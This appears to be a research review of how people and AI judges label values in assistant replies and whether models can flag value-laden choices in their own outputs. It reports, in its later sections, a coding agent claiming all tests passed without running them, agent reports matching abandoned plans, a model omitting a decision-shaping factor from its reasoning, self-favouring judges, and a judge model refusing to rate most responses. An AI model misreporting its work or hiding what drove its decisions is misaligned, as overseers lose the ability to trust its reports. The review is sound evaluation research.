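Blind labelling of assistant conversations is possible. For a study of how people use Claude for emotional support, Anthropic had three raters independently label 11 conversations, discuss their disagreements, and then independently label a total of 100. It then compared their labels with Claude's. The questions, such as whether Claude had pushed back against the user, were much simpler than asking for an open list of values. Such lists would be harder to compare, because two people's labels rarely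 match word for word.

### Anthropic's follow-up with 339 values

A fixed list removes that difficulty. For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), researchers manually merged the 3,307 values into 339. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. Claude then labelled each value as present or absent in each conversation, producing about 105 million labels.

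This format avoids ambiguous blanks, but a list this long can produce many false alarms. Suppose four of the 339 values apply to a conversation, and the labeller finds all four but wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 335. It will add 3.35 false marks on average, so nearly half of its marks will be wrong.

Anthropic's researchers relied on four axes rather than single labels. They derived the axes from the 339 values by finding which ones tend to occur together, after controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

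| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation |

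The axes capture 15 per cent of the variation between conversations. The differences between models are small by comparison. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14, a gap of 0.38. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian.

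If the labeller makes the same errors at the same rates for each model, comparisons between models will understate the differences but get their direction right. Comparisons between languages are riskier. A labeller that mistakes Hindi's polite forms for warmth would report a difference even if Claude gave the same advice in Hindi as in English.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes how Anthropic checked for language bias in its labelling. The labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the three Claude models whose outputs it labelled. Researchers reviewed labels manually and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation keeps the content of a conversation roughly fixed, so any change in the labels comes from the labeller or the translation, not from what Claude decided to say. Anthropic could not rule out remaining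 language biases. Its post gives no agreement figures and refers readers to an appendix for methods and limitations.

The profiles match how users and staff describe the models, which the post treats as another sign that the method works. They see Sonnet 4.6 as warm and Opus 4.7 as more inclined to hedge. The Decoder objects that the match isn't an independent check, because Anthropic had already described its models in these terms. The Decoder also reports that only the first two axes have truly opposite ends, because a conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution.

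For someone studying advice, a more basic limitation of the format is that the labels record which values come up in a reply but not which way the advice went. "Career growth" and "family duty" could both be present in the constructed reply and also in one that told the user to turn the job down.

### Adding the direction of the advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether models' advice on 4,941 dilemmas follows the values that the models say they would encourage. In their labeller, ValueJudge, GPT-4.1-mini first identifies which of Schwartz's ten values are present in a reply. GPT-4.1 then scores the direction of each value as 1 if the advice favours acting on it, −1 if the advice favours acting against it, and 0 if the reply discusses the value without taking a side.

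Two people independently used the same method to label 240 texts written by GPT-4o. Their kappa was 0.81 for the full set of labels, with "absent" counted as a fourth option. For whether a value was present at all, the paper gives a kappa of 0.75 in the main text and 0.81 in the appendix. The appendix figure is more plausible. Any disagreement about presence is also a disagreement on the full label, so a presence kappa of 0.75 would fit with a full kappa of 0.81 only if the annotators found about half of the ten values in a typical text, which the instructions make unlikely.

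Those instructions probably explain much of the high agreement. The judge may count a value only if removing it would change the recommendation and the text contains explicit evidence for it. It must leave a value out unless it is at least 80 per cent certain, and must prefer missing a value to including a vague one. The researchers also revised the definitions while comparing the judge's labels with people's. Benevolence, for example, applies only when the advice clearly puts the welfare of a specific close person first.

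Under these rules, the constructed reply would probably get a 1 for achievement because it recommends the better job. The regular visits might get a 0 for benevolence, or no label. The higher salary has no obvious label, since the definition of power covers influence and standing but leaves out wealth, which Schwartz includes. The judge would record nothing for the order of the arguments or the missing siblings. But its labels would distinguish this reply from one that recommended staying, which a list of the values present might not do.

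ValueJudge agreed with people less well (kappa of about 0.62) than people agreed with each other. According to the main text, this was measured on 240 examples, but the appendix describes 160 pieces of text by GPT-4o-mini, which the two annotators labelled together, agreeing on one answer for each.

The rule against implied values may also explain some of the apparent suppression of values in the study. Rakshit and colleagues report that GPT-4o often brought up values such as achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its final reply. Values tend to be explicit in reasoning but are often only implicit in advice, so a judge that requires explicit evidence could find a value in the reasoning and miss it in advice that still served it. The researchers acknowledge that their judge may miss implicit values.

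### Endorsing limits on human rights

Other researchers ask a single question about each reply instead of offering a list of values. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios in which a government restricts a right for the sake of something else. In one, everyone finishing their education must do three months of community service. GPT-4.1 rated each written response from 1 (strongly rejects the measure) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused to rate more than half of the responses.

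Two graduate students independently rated 100 of the responses. They gave the same score to 56 per cent and were within one point on 95 per cent. Their kappa was 0.43, which understates how closely they agreed because it counts near misses as full disagreements.

The judge matched one student exactly on 80 per cent of the responses and the other on 62 per cent. It agreed with each student more than they agreed with each other, which could happen if its ratings tended to fall between theirs. The students' exact agreement fell to 18 per cent on GPT-4o's responses, but the sample contained only 11 of these.

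Samway and colleagues also asked four people to rate 20 of the scenarios themselves, to say how far they personally endorsed each measure.

| | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| What does this response endorse? | 56% | 95% |
| Do you endorse this measure? | 21% | 60% |

The two groups were small and rated different material, but the gap between them is large. One of the four raters never chose "strongly endorse", while another chose it for 40 per cent of the scenarios. People can apparently agree fairly well about which side a reply takes while disagreeing about whether it should take that side, which is a good reason for a codebook to ask the two questions separately.

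### Checking replies against a list of requirements

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the still narrower question of whether assistants encourage unhealthy attachment. The benchmark uses nine requirements for how an assistant should behave, such as not flattering users and not presenting itself as a replacement for human company. It has 969 opening messages, some written by real users and others reworded from real ones. Its 3,147 checks each test whether a reply breaks one particular requirement.

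Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. They agreed on 88.9 per cent, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them on 86.7 per cent, with a kappa of 0.71. With only 30 replies per person, the judge's kappa with individual annotators varied widely, from 0.43 to 0.86.

The kappas are high partly because violations were common among these replies. The published figures imply that the annotators found a violation in either roughly a third or roughly two-thirds of the replies. If only 5 per cent of replies had broken a requirement, annotators with the same error rate would have had a kappa of about 0.40 instead of 0.76, so the published kappa is a poor guide to how well people would label a rare value.

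The way the team built the benchmark also hides some errors. They included a check only where Claude Opus 4.6 had judged that an earlier reply broke the requirement. If that model regularly misses some kind of flattery, that kind may never enter the benchmark, and a comparison on the benchmark's items won't reveal the omission.

The human check does not measure how stable a model's behaviour is, either. Huang, Zhu and colleagues reworded each of 18 messages in three ways, without changing the meaning, and gave them to six models. The verdict changed in 21.9 per cent of 324 comparisons. Verdicts on tactics that prolong the conversation changed most often (38.9 per cent), and verdicts on imitated human speech changed least often (8.3 per cent). The models' replies probably vary somewhat even when the message stays the same, so the rewording may not have caused every change. Whatever the cause,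 one accurately labelled reply is weak evidence of how an assistant usually behaves.

Averages over many replies are much more stable than labels of single replies. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the judge, the ranking of the 26 models hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.96). This is good evidence for the order of the models but not for any particular label, because judges can disagree about many single replies and still produce nearly the same ranking.

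### Whether narrower questions explain the higher figures

The table adds the study by Ariel and Laban, who judged whether replies comforted users instead of helping them.

| Study | Question about each reply | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakshit and colleagues | Which of ten values does it favour or oppose? | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.62 |
| Huang, Zhu and colleagues | Does it break this requirement? | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.71 |
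| Ariel and Laban | Has comfort displaced help? | Kappa about 0.59 | Weighted kappa 0.57 and 0.64, on a four-point score |
| Samway and colleagues | How far does it endorse the measure, from 1 to 5? | Kappa 0.43 | Same score on 62% and 80% |

Agreement was highest in the study with ten values and lowest for a single question about endorsement, so narrow questions are not enough to produce high agreement. The number of answer options, the treatment of near misses and the balance of cases explain part of this order. For example, displacement was rare in the replies that Ariel and Laban labelled.

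Rules about evidence probably affect reliability at least as much as the number of questions does. ValueJudge has ten values, but its instructions exclude anything implied, uncertain or unnecessary to the recommendation. The requirements in *EUDAIMONIA* describe behaviour that an annotator can usually point to, such as unsolicited praise. Ariel and Laban's annotators had to decide what a reply put first, which leaves more to judgement. These explanations are tentative because the studies used different replies and different people. A direct test would have the same people label the same replies under both kinds of rule, with enough time between rounds to forget their first labels.

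A strict rule that improves agreement can also miss some value-laden choices. The constructed reply steers the user towards the job, but it would probably pass all nine *EUDAIMONIA* checks. It doesn't flatter the user, claim to have feelings or try to prolong the conversation.

A narrow question can still reveal an omission that someone anticipated. For example, one of the nine requirements is that an assistant should disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a real person, so staying silent in that situation counts as a violation.

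Each such question covers one kind of omission. None of these studies had people independently mark every value-laden choice in assistants' replies, so their figures don't show how well people would agree on that task.

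## Whether a model can flag the value-laden choices in its own outputs

An assistant could mark value-laden choices in its own replies (*self-flagging*). After the constructed reply about the job offer, for example, it could add that its advice puts the user's career ahead of living near their mother, and that it hasn't considered what the brother and sister could do. No published study appears to test directly how well models do this, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

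Self-flagging can go wrong in three ways. The model may miss choices (low recall), flag things that aren't choices, such as the arithmetic about salary and rent (low precision), or flag a real choice but misreport what led to it (low *faithfulness*). For example, the assistant's explanation is wrong if it attributes the job recommendation to protecting the user's independence, but the assistant would have recommended staying if the pay rise had been smaller.

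A model's success at labelling other people's text is evidence of its recall and precision, but not of its faithfulness. Even for recall, Skorski and Landowska based their estimates on posts and news, not on assistants' replies.

### Reasons for and against expecting it to work

The assistant has the whole conversation, including, for instance, any request for a one-sided letter. Models are also good at recognising values in short, clear texts. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions, with each option an action meant to express a different one of Schwartz's ten values. Four models picked the action that best fitted a given value 88.7 per cent of the time on average, and two human experts averaged 91.3 per cent on a sample of 50 questions. Real advice is harder to label, because a sentence can serve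 several values or none.

The model that wrote a reply has the full context, but a researcher can give the same conversation to another model. The first model therefore has a lasting advantage only if it can also report something about how it produced the reply.

A model may be unable to flag the value-laden choices in its own outputs, for three main reasons. A default can look neutral to whoever holds it, the text doesn't show what was left out, and a model has the same blind spots when checking its writing as when producing it.

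The point about omissions is only partly right. The user's message mentions the brother and sister, so a model could compare it with the reply and notice that the reply leaves them out. If the user had never mentioned them, this comparison wouldn't reveal that the assistant should have asked who else could help. The model would have to imagine a better reply, as a human annotator would.

Nobody seems to have tested whether models treat their own defaults as neutral, but there is evidence that they share defaults. When Huang, Qin and colleagues let ten models choose freely among the actions, the models favoured almost the same values. The correlation between any two models' value totals was 0.99 or higher, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Models with similar totals may still have answered individual questions differently. They may also have agreed because two of them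 wrote all the options, or because the actions for some values were more sensible. Still, if every model leans the same way, asking a second model to check the first one's advice may not reveal the lean.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

A model that rates its own way of answering as clearly better may not notice that another writer could reasonably have answered differently. Studies of language models as judges offer indirect evidence on this, because the judges rate quality rather than mark value-laden choices.

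In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The table shows the average ranks for four of the models, calculated from the published results.

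| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the other judges gave them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5's moderate gap could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. The gaps therefore don't show which model is most biased.

Naming the models reduced the average gap by only 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to features such as style or preferred kinds of evidence. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a model was wrong to prefer its own. It does show that models' answers match their own preferences more closely than they match other models' preferences.

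In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge preferred its own wrong or inferior answer and replaced that answer with another model's similarly poor one. The same judge often preferred the replacement too. Only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained after this comparison, so most of it arose because judges could not tell good answers from bad ones on questions they found hard.

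The models in that study are old, and larger ones often kept more of their self-preference. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 65.4 per cent to 23.3 points above the comparison. Inability to see a problem harms self-flagging as much as favouritism does, because the model misses the choice in both cases. Hiding who wrote the reply could reduce favouritism, but it wouldn't help a model that can't see the problem in anyone's text.

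When a model flags choices in its latest reply, the reply is normally identified as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of this identification from that of writing style by having models judge selections instead of written answers. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told whose selections they were scoring. Scores rose when selections were labelled as the judge's own and fell when they were labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Ansari and colleagues found almost no such effect from naming the models, so it may depend on the task or the wording.

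In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used a format closer to flagging, in which judges decide whether an output meets each criterion on a list. They measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when its own output had failed it, then divided that rate by the same rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

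On programming problems with automatic tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 judged 97 per cent of the criteria correctly overall, so it seldom made this mistake with other models' code, which partly explains the large ratio. On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so it judged its own outputs more strictly than other models'. These two ratios are less certain because the correct answers came from a majority vote of five models.

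Self-preference was stronger for criteria that described faults and for subjects such as communication. If a model treats "value-laden" as a criticism, the same bias may well lead it to flag too few of the choices in its own replies. Asking it where another reasonable writer could have answered differently might reduce the problem.

Majority votes by several judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Using a different model as the checker doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that function similarly to themselves.

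### Whether models can report what shaped their answers

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, come closest to testing whether a flag would be faithful. They had models choose between two options, such as drugs whose efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence were each low, medium or high, and name the attribute that mattered most. From many choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute, then used the weights to predict new choices and identify the attribute that mattered most in each.

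The predictions matched 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated one only 61.0 per cent of the time. Even with four attributes to choose from, a model that named any attribute on which its chosen option was better would match roughly half the time if the researchers drew the levels evenly, so 61.0 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. However, the estimated attribute could itself be wrong, particularly where the method predicted the wrong choice.

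Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the one estimated to have driven the decision 61.3 per cent of the time. Models that had just made the decision were therefore no better at identifying what drove it than models that had not.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got more encouraging results by giving models preferences the researchers already knew. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each person gave random weights to five attributes, and these weights never appeared in the training data. The models then reported the weights without seeing their own choices.

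| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on accurate reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The training also improved the models' descriptions of preferences the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. They acknowledge that the original training may have taught the models to describe the new preferences without inspecting their own workings. The models also received a list of attributes to weigh, whereas an assistant would have to notice the choices in its advice before it could flag them.

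Claims that models can inspect their own internal states are contested. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added patterns representing a concept to models' internal activity and found that the models could sometimes detect the change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) later added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these trials as tampering, which suggests that they detected something unusual rather than the intervention itself. In other tests, where models predicted labels based on their own internal states, simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well.

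*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study it reviews, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

A model can flag value-laden choices by rereading its reply, without special access to how it produced the reply. Under the criteria in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), such a flag would not count as introspection, because the model could infer it from text it had already produced. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) likewise do not count a model's account of how it wrote a creative text as introspection. Flags made by rereading could still have good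 recall and precision.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes, as a practical standard, that a model with access to its own workings should describe them better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. If a second model flags choices in the constructed reply just as accurately, there is little reason to ask the model that wrote it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions but are missing from their written reasoning. They changed one detail of an application for a job, a loan or a university place, then checked whether the model's decision changed and whether its reasoning cited the detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where its decision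 changed. In one case, two applications had identical finances, but it called the debts too high in one and acceptable in the other.

The 12.4 per cent is only a rough recall rate for hidden influences, because the researchers collected just one response to each version. Some decisions probably changed by chance, and in those cases the model was right not to cite religion. Models did cite many other influences. The study still shows that an explanation can be plausible yet omit a detail that affects decisions.

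### Stated priorities and actual advice

A model might also look for value-laden choices by comparing its reply with its stated values, but this would work poorly if those values don't predict its advice. Huang, Qin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.32 between the values that models endorsed on a questionnaire and those they favoured in the multiple-choice dilemmas. The correlation for people was 0.41, so the problem isn't unique to models. Using ValueJudge, Rakshit and colleagues also found a gap between stated values and advice.

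The gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values with rankings based on their choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick one of two values. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about its stated values, because this removed weak preferences from the ranking.

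When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because few clear choices remained. A self-flagging prompt that demands one dominant value could therefore produce a confident answer where the model has no settled priority. A better prompt would allow "depends" and ask what it depends on.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking in its instructions before it made the choices. This did not reliably make the choices match the ranking better, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. Giving an assistant its own stated values is therefore unlikely to be enough to make its flags accurate.

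### Agents' reports on their own work

AI agents that write software already describe their own work to users. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The average report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions. This is unsurprising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Nobody had asked the agents to list everything, so the figure doesn't predict how many value-laden choices a model would flag when asked.

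The reports' omissions and errors are more relevant. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the actual work (correlation 0.55). This may partly be an artifact of the measurement, because a log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. Still, an assistant that planned to give balanced advice might similarly describe its reply as balanced when it wasn't.

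The study also shows the risk of having a model check such reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader found unsupported, and rejected only 7 of the 36 that the reader found supported. Its kappa with the reader was 0.185. Most of the sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the study can't show whether the shared model family caused the leniency.

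There is less evidence about precision. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, had agents learn an unwritten rule by observing a group whose members also had irrelevant habits. The agents copied the habits along with the rule. In one case the rule was to include a particular symbol, but the agent concluded that it also had to use a second symbol and two specific words. The rules were arbitrary and invented for the experiment, so this is only an analogy. But a model that learns self-flagging from examples could learn to flag every sentence containing "important".

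### Tests of self-flagging

The tests below are proposals, except where they borrow a design from a named study.

The most direct test would compare a model's flags on its own replies with a list pooled from other labelers. Several people and other models would label the same replies without seeing the model's flags. Reviewers would then decide which marks were real value-laden choices, without knowing who had made them. The model's recall would be the share of the pooled choices that it flagged. Its precision would be the share of its flags that the reviewers accepted, including any that the pool had missed.

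Other models should also flag the value-laden choices in the same replies, to test whether the model that wrote them has any advantage. That model could check some of its replies a second time after being told that someone else wrote them. If it flags more choices the second time, knowing that it wrote the replies probably makes it more lenient.

Another test would sample many replies to one prompt. Suppose an assistant answers the user with the job offer 100 times. It recommends taking the job in 70 replies and staying in 30, and it mentions the brother and sister in 15. The replies differ in what they recommend and whether they mention the siblings, so researchers could check whether each reply flags those choices. People would still have to separate value-laden differences from differences in wording. This test can't reveal a default that appears in all 100 replies. Adding replies from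 other models may not help much if those models share the default, so the sample should include replies written by people.

Researchers could also change one choice in a reply and see whether the flags change. If they add a sentence about asking the siblings for help, the flag about leaving the siblings out should disappear. If it stays, the model may be adding the same warning to any advice about families. This tests whether flags depend on the text, but not whether they are faithful.

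To test faithfulness, researchers could change the user's message instead, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with applications. Suppose the assistant recommends the job in 80 of 100 replies when it pays 30 per cent more, but in only 35 when it pays 5 per cent more. Pay clearly affects the advice, so explanations that mention only independence are incomplete. Researchers must sample many replies to each version, because a single changed recommendation could be due to chance.

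A stricter test would be to train a model to have a known preference, as Plunkett and colleagues did. Researchers could train it to favour independence over family duty by a set amount, then check whether it flags this preference in ordinary advice without being given a list of attributes to choose from.

### Estimating how many choices everyone missed

A pooled list can still be incomplete. *Capture–recapture estimation*, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many items two searches both missed. If two annotators flag *n*₁ and *n*₂ real choices and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

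*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose Ana flags 20 choices in a set of replies, Ben flags 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ana found two-thirds of Ben's choices, so we estimate that her 20 flags are two-thirds of all choices, which would make the total 30. Together they found 25 different choices, so they probably both missed about five.

| | 10 shared | 14 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Different choices found | 25 | 21 |
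| Estimated total | 30 | 21.4 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 5 | 0.4 |

The 14 shared flags could mean that Ana and Ben were both thorough and independent, so that their list is almost complete, or that they have the same blind spots. Suppose there are 30 choices, including nine omissions that neither of them would notice. Ana could still flag 20 of the other 21 and Ben 15, with 14 in common. The estimate of Ana's recall would then be 93 per cent, when her actual recall is 67 per cent.

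This is a particular risk if the two annotators are the model that wrote the text and a fresh copy of it. Even different models may be too alike, since strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

False flags instead bias the estimate upward. If five of Ana's 20 flags and three of Ben's 15 are not real choices, and none of these are among the 10 they share, the corrected estimate is 15 × 12 / 10 = 18 instead of 30. Reviewers need to remove false flags before estimating the total. Small samples also add uncertainty. With 10 shared flags, the standard error of the estimated total is about 3.4 choices, even if all the assumptions hold.

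To check for shared blind spots, researchers could take replies that mention the brother and sister, delete those passages, and see whether each annotator notices. If Ana and Ben each independently miss half of 20 such deletions, they should have about five misses in common. If they miss the same ten, the capture–recapture estimate will be too low for omissions of that kind.
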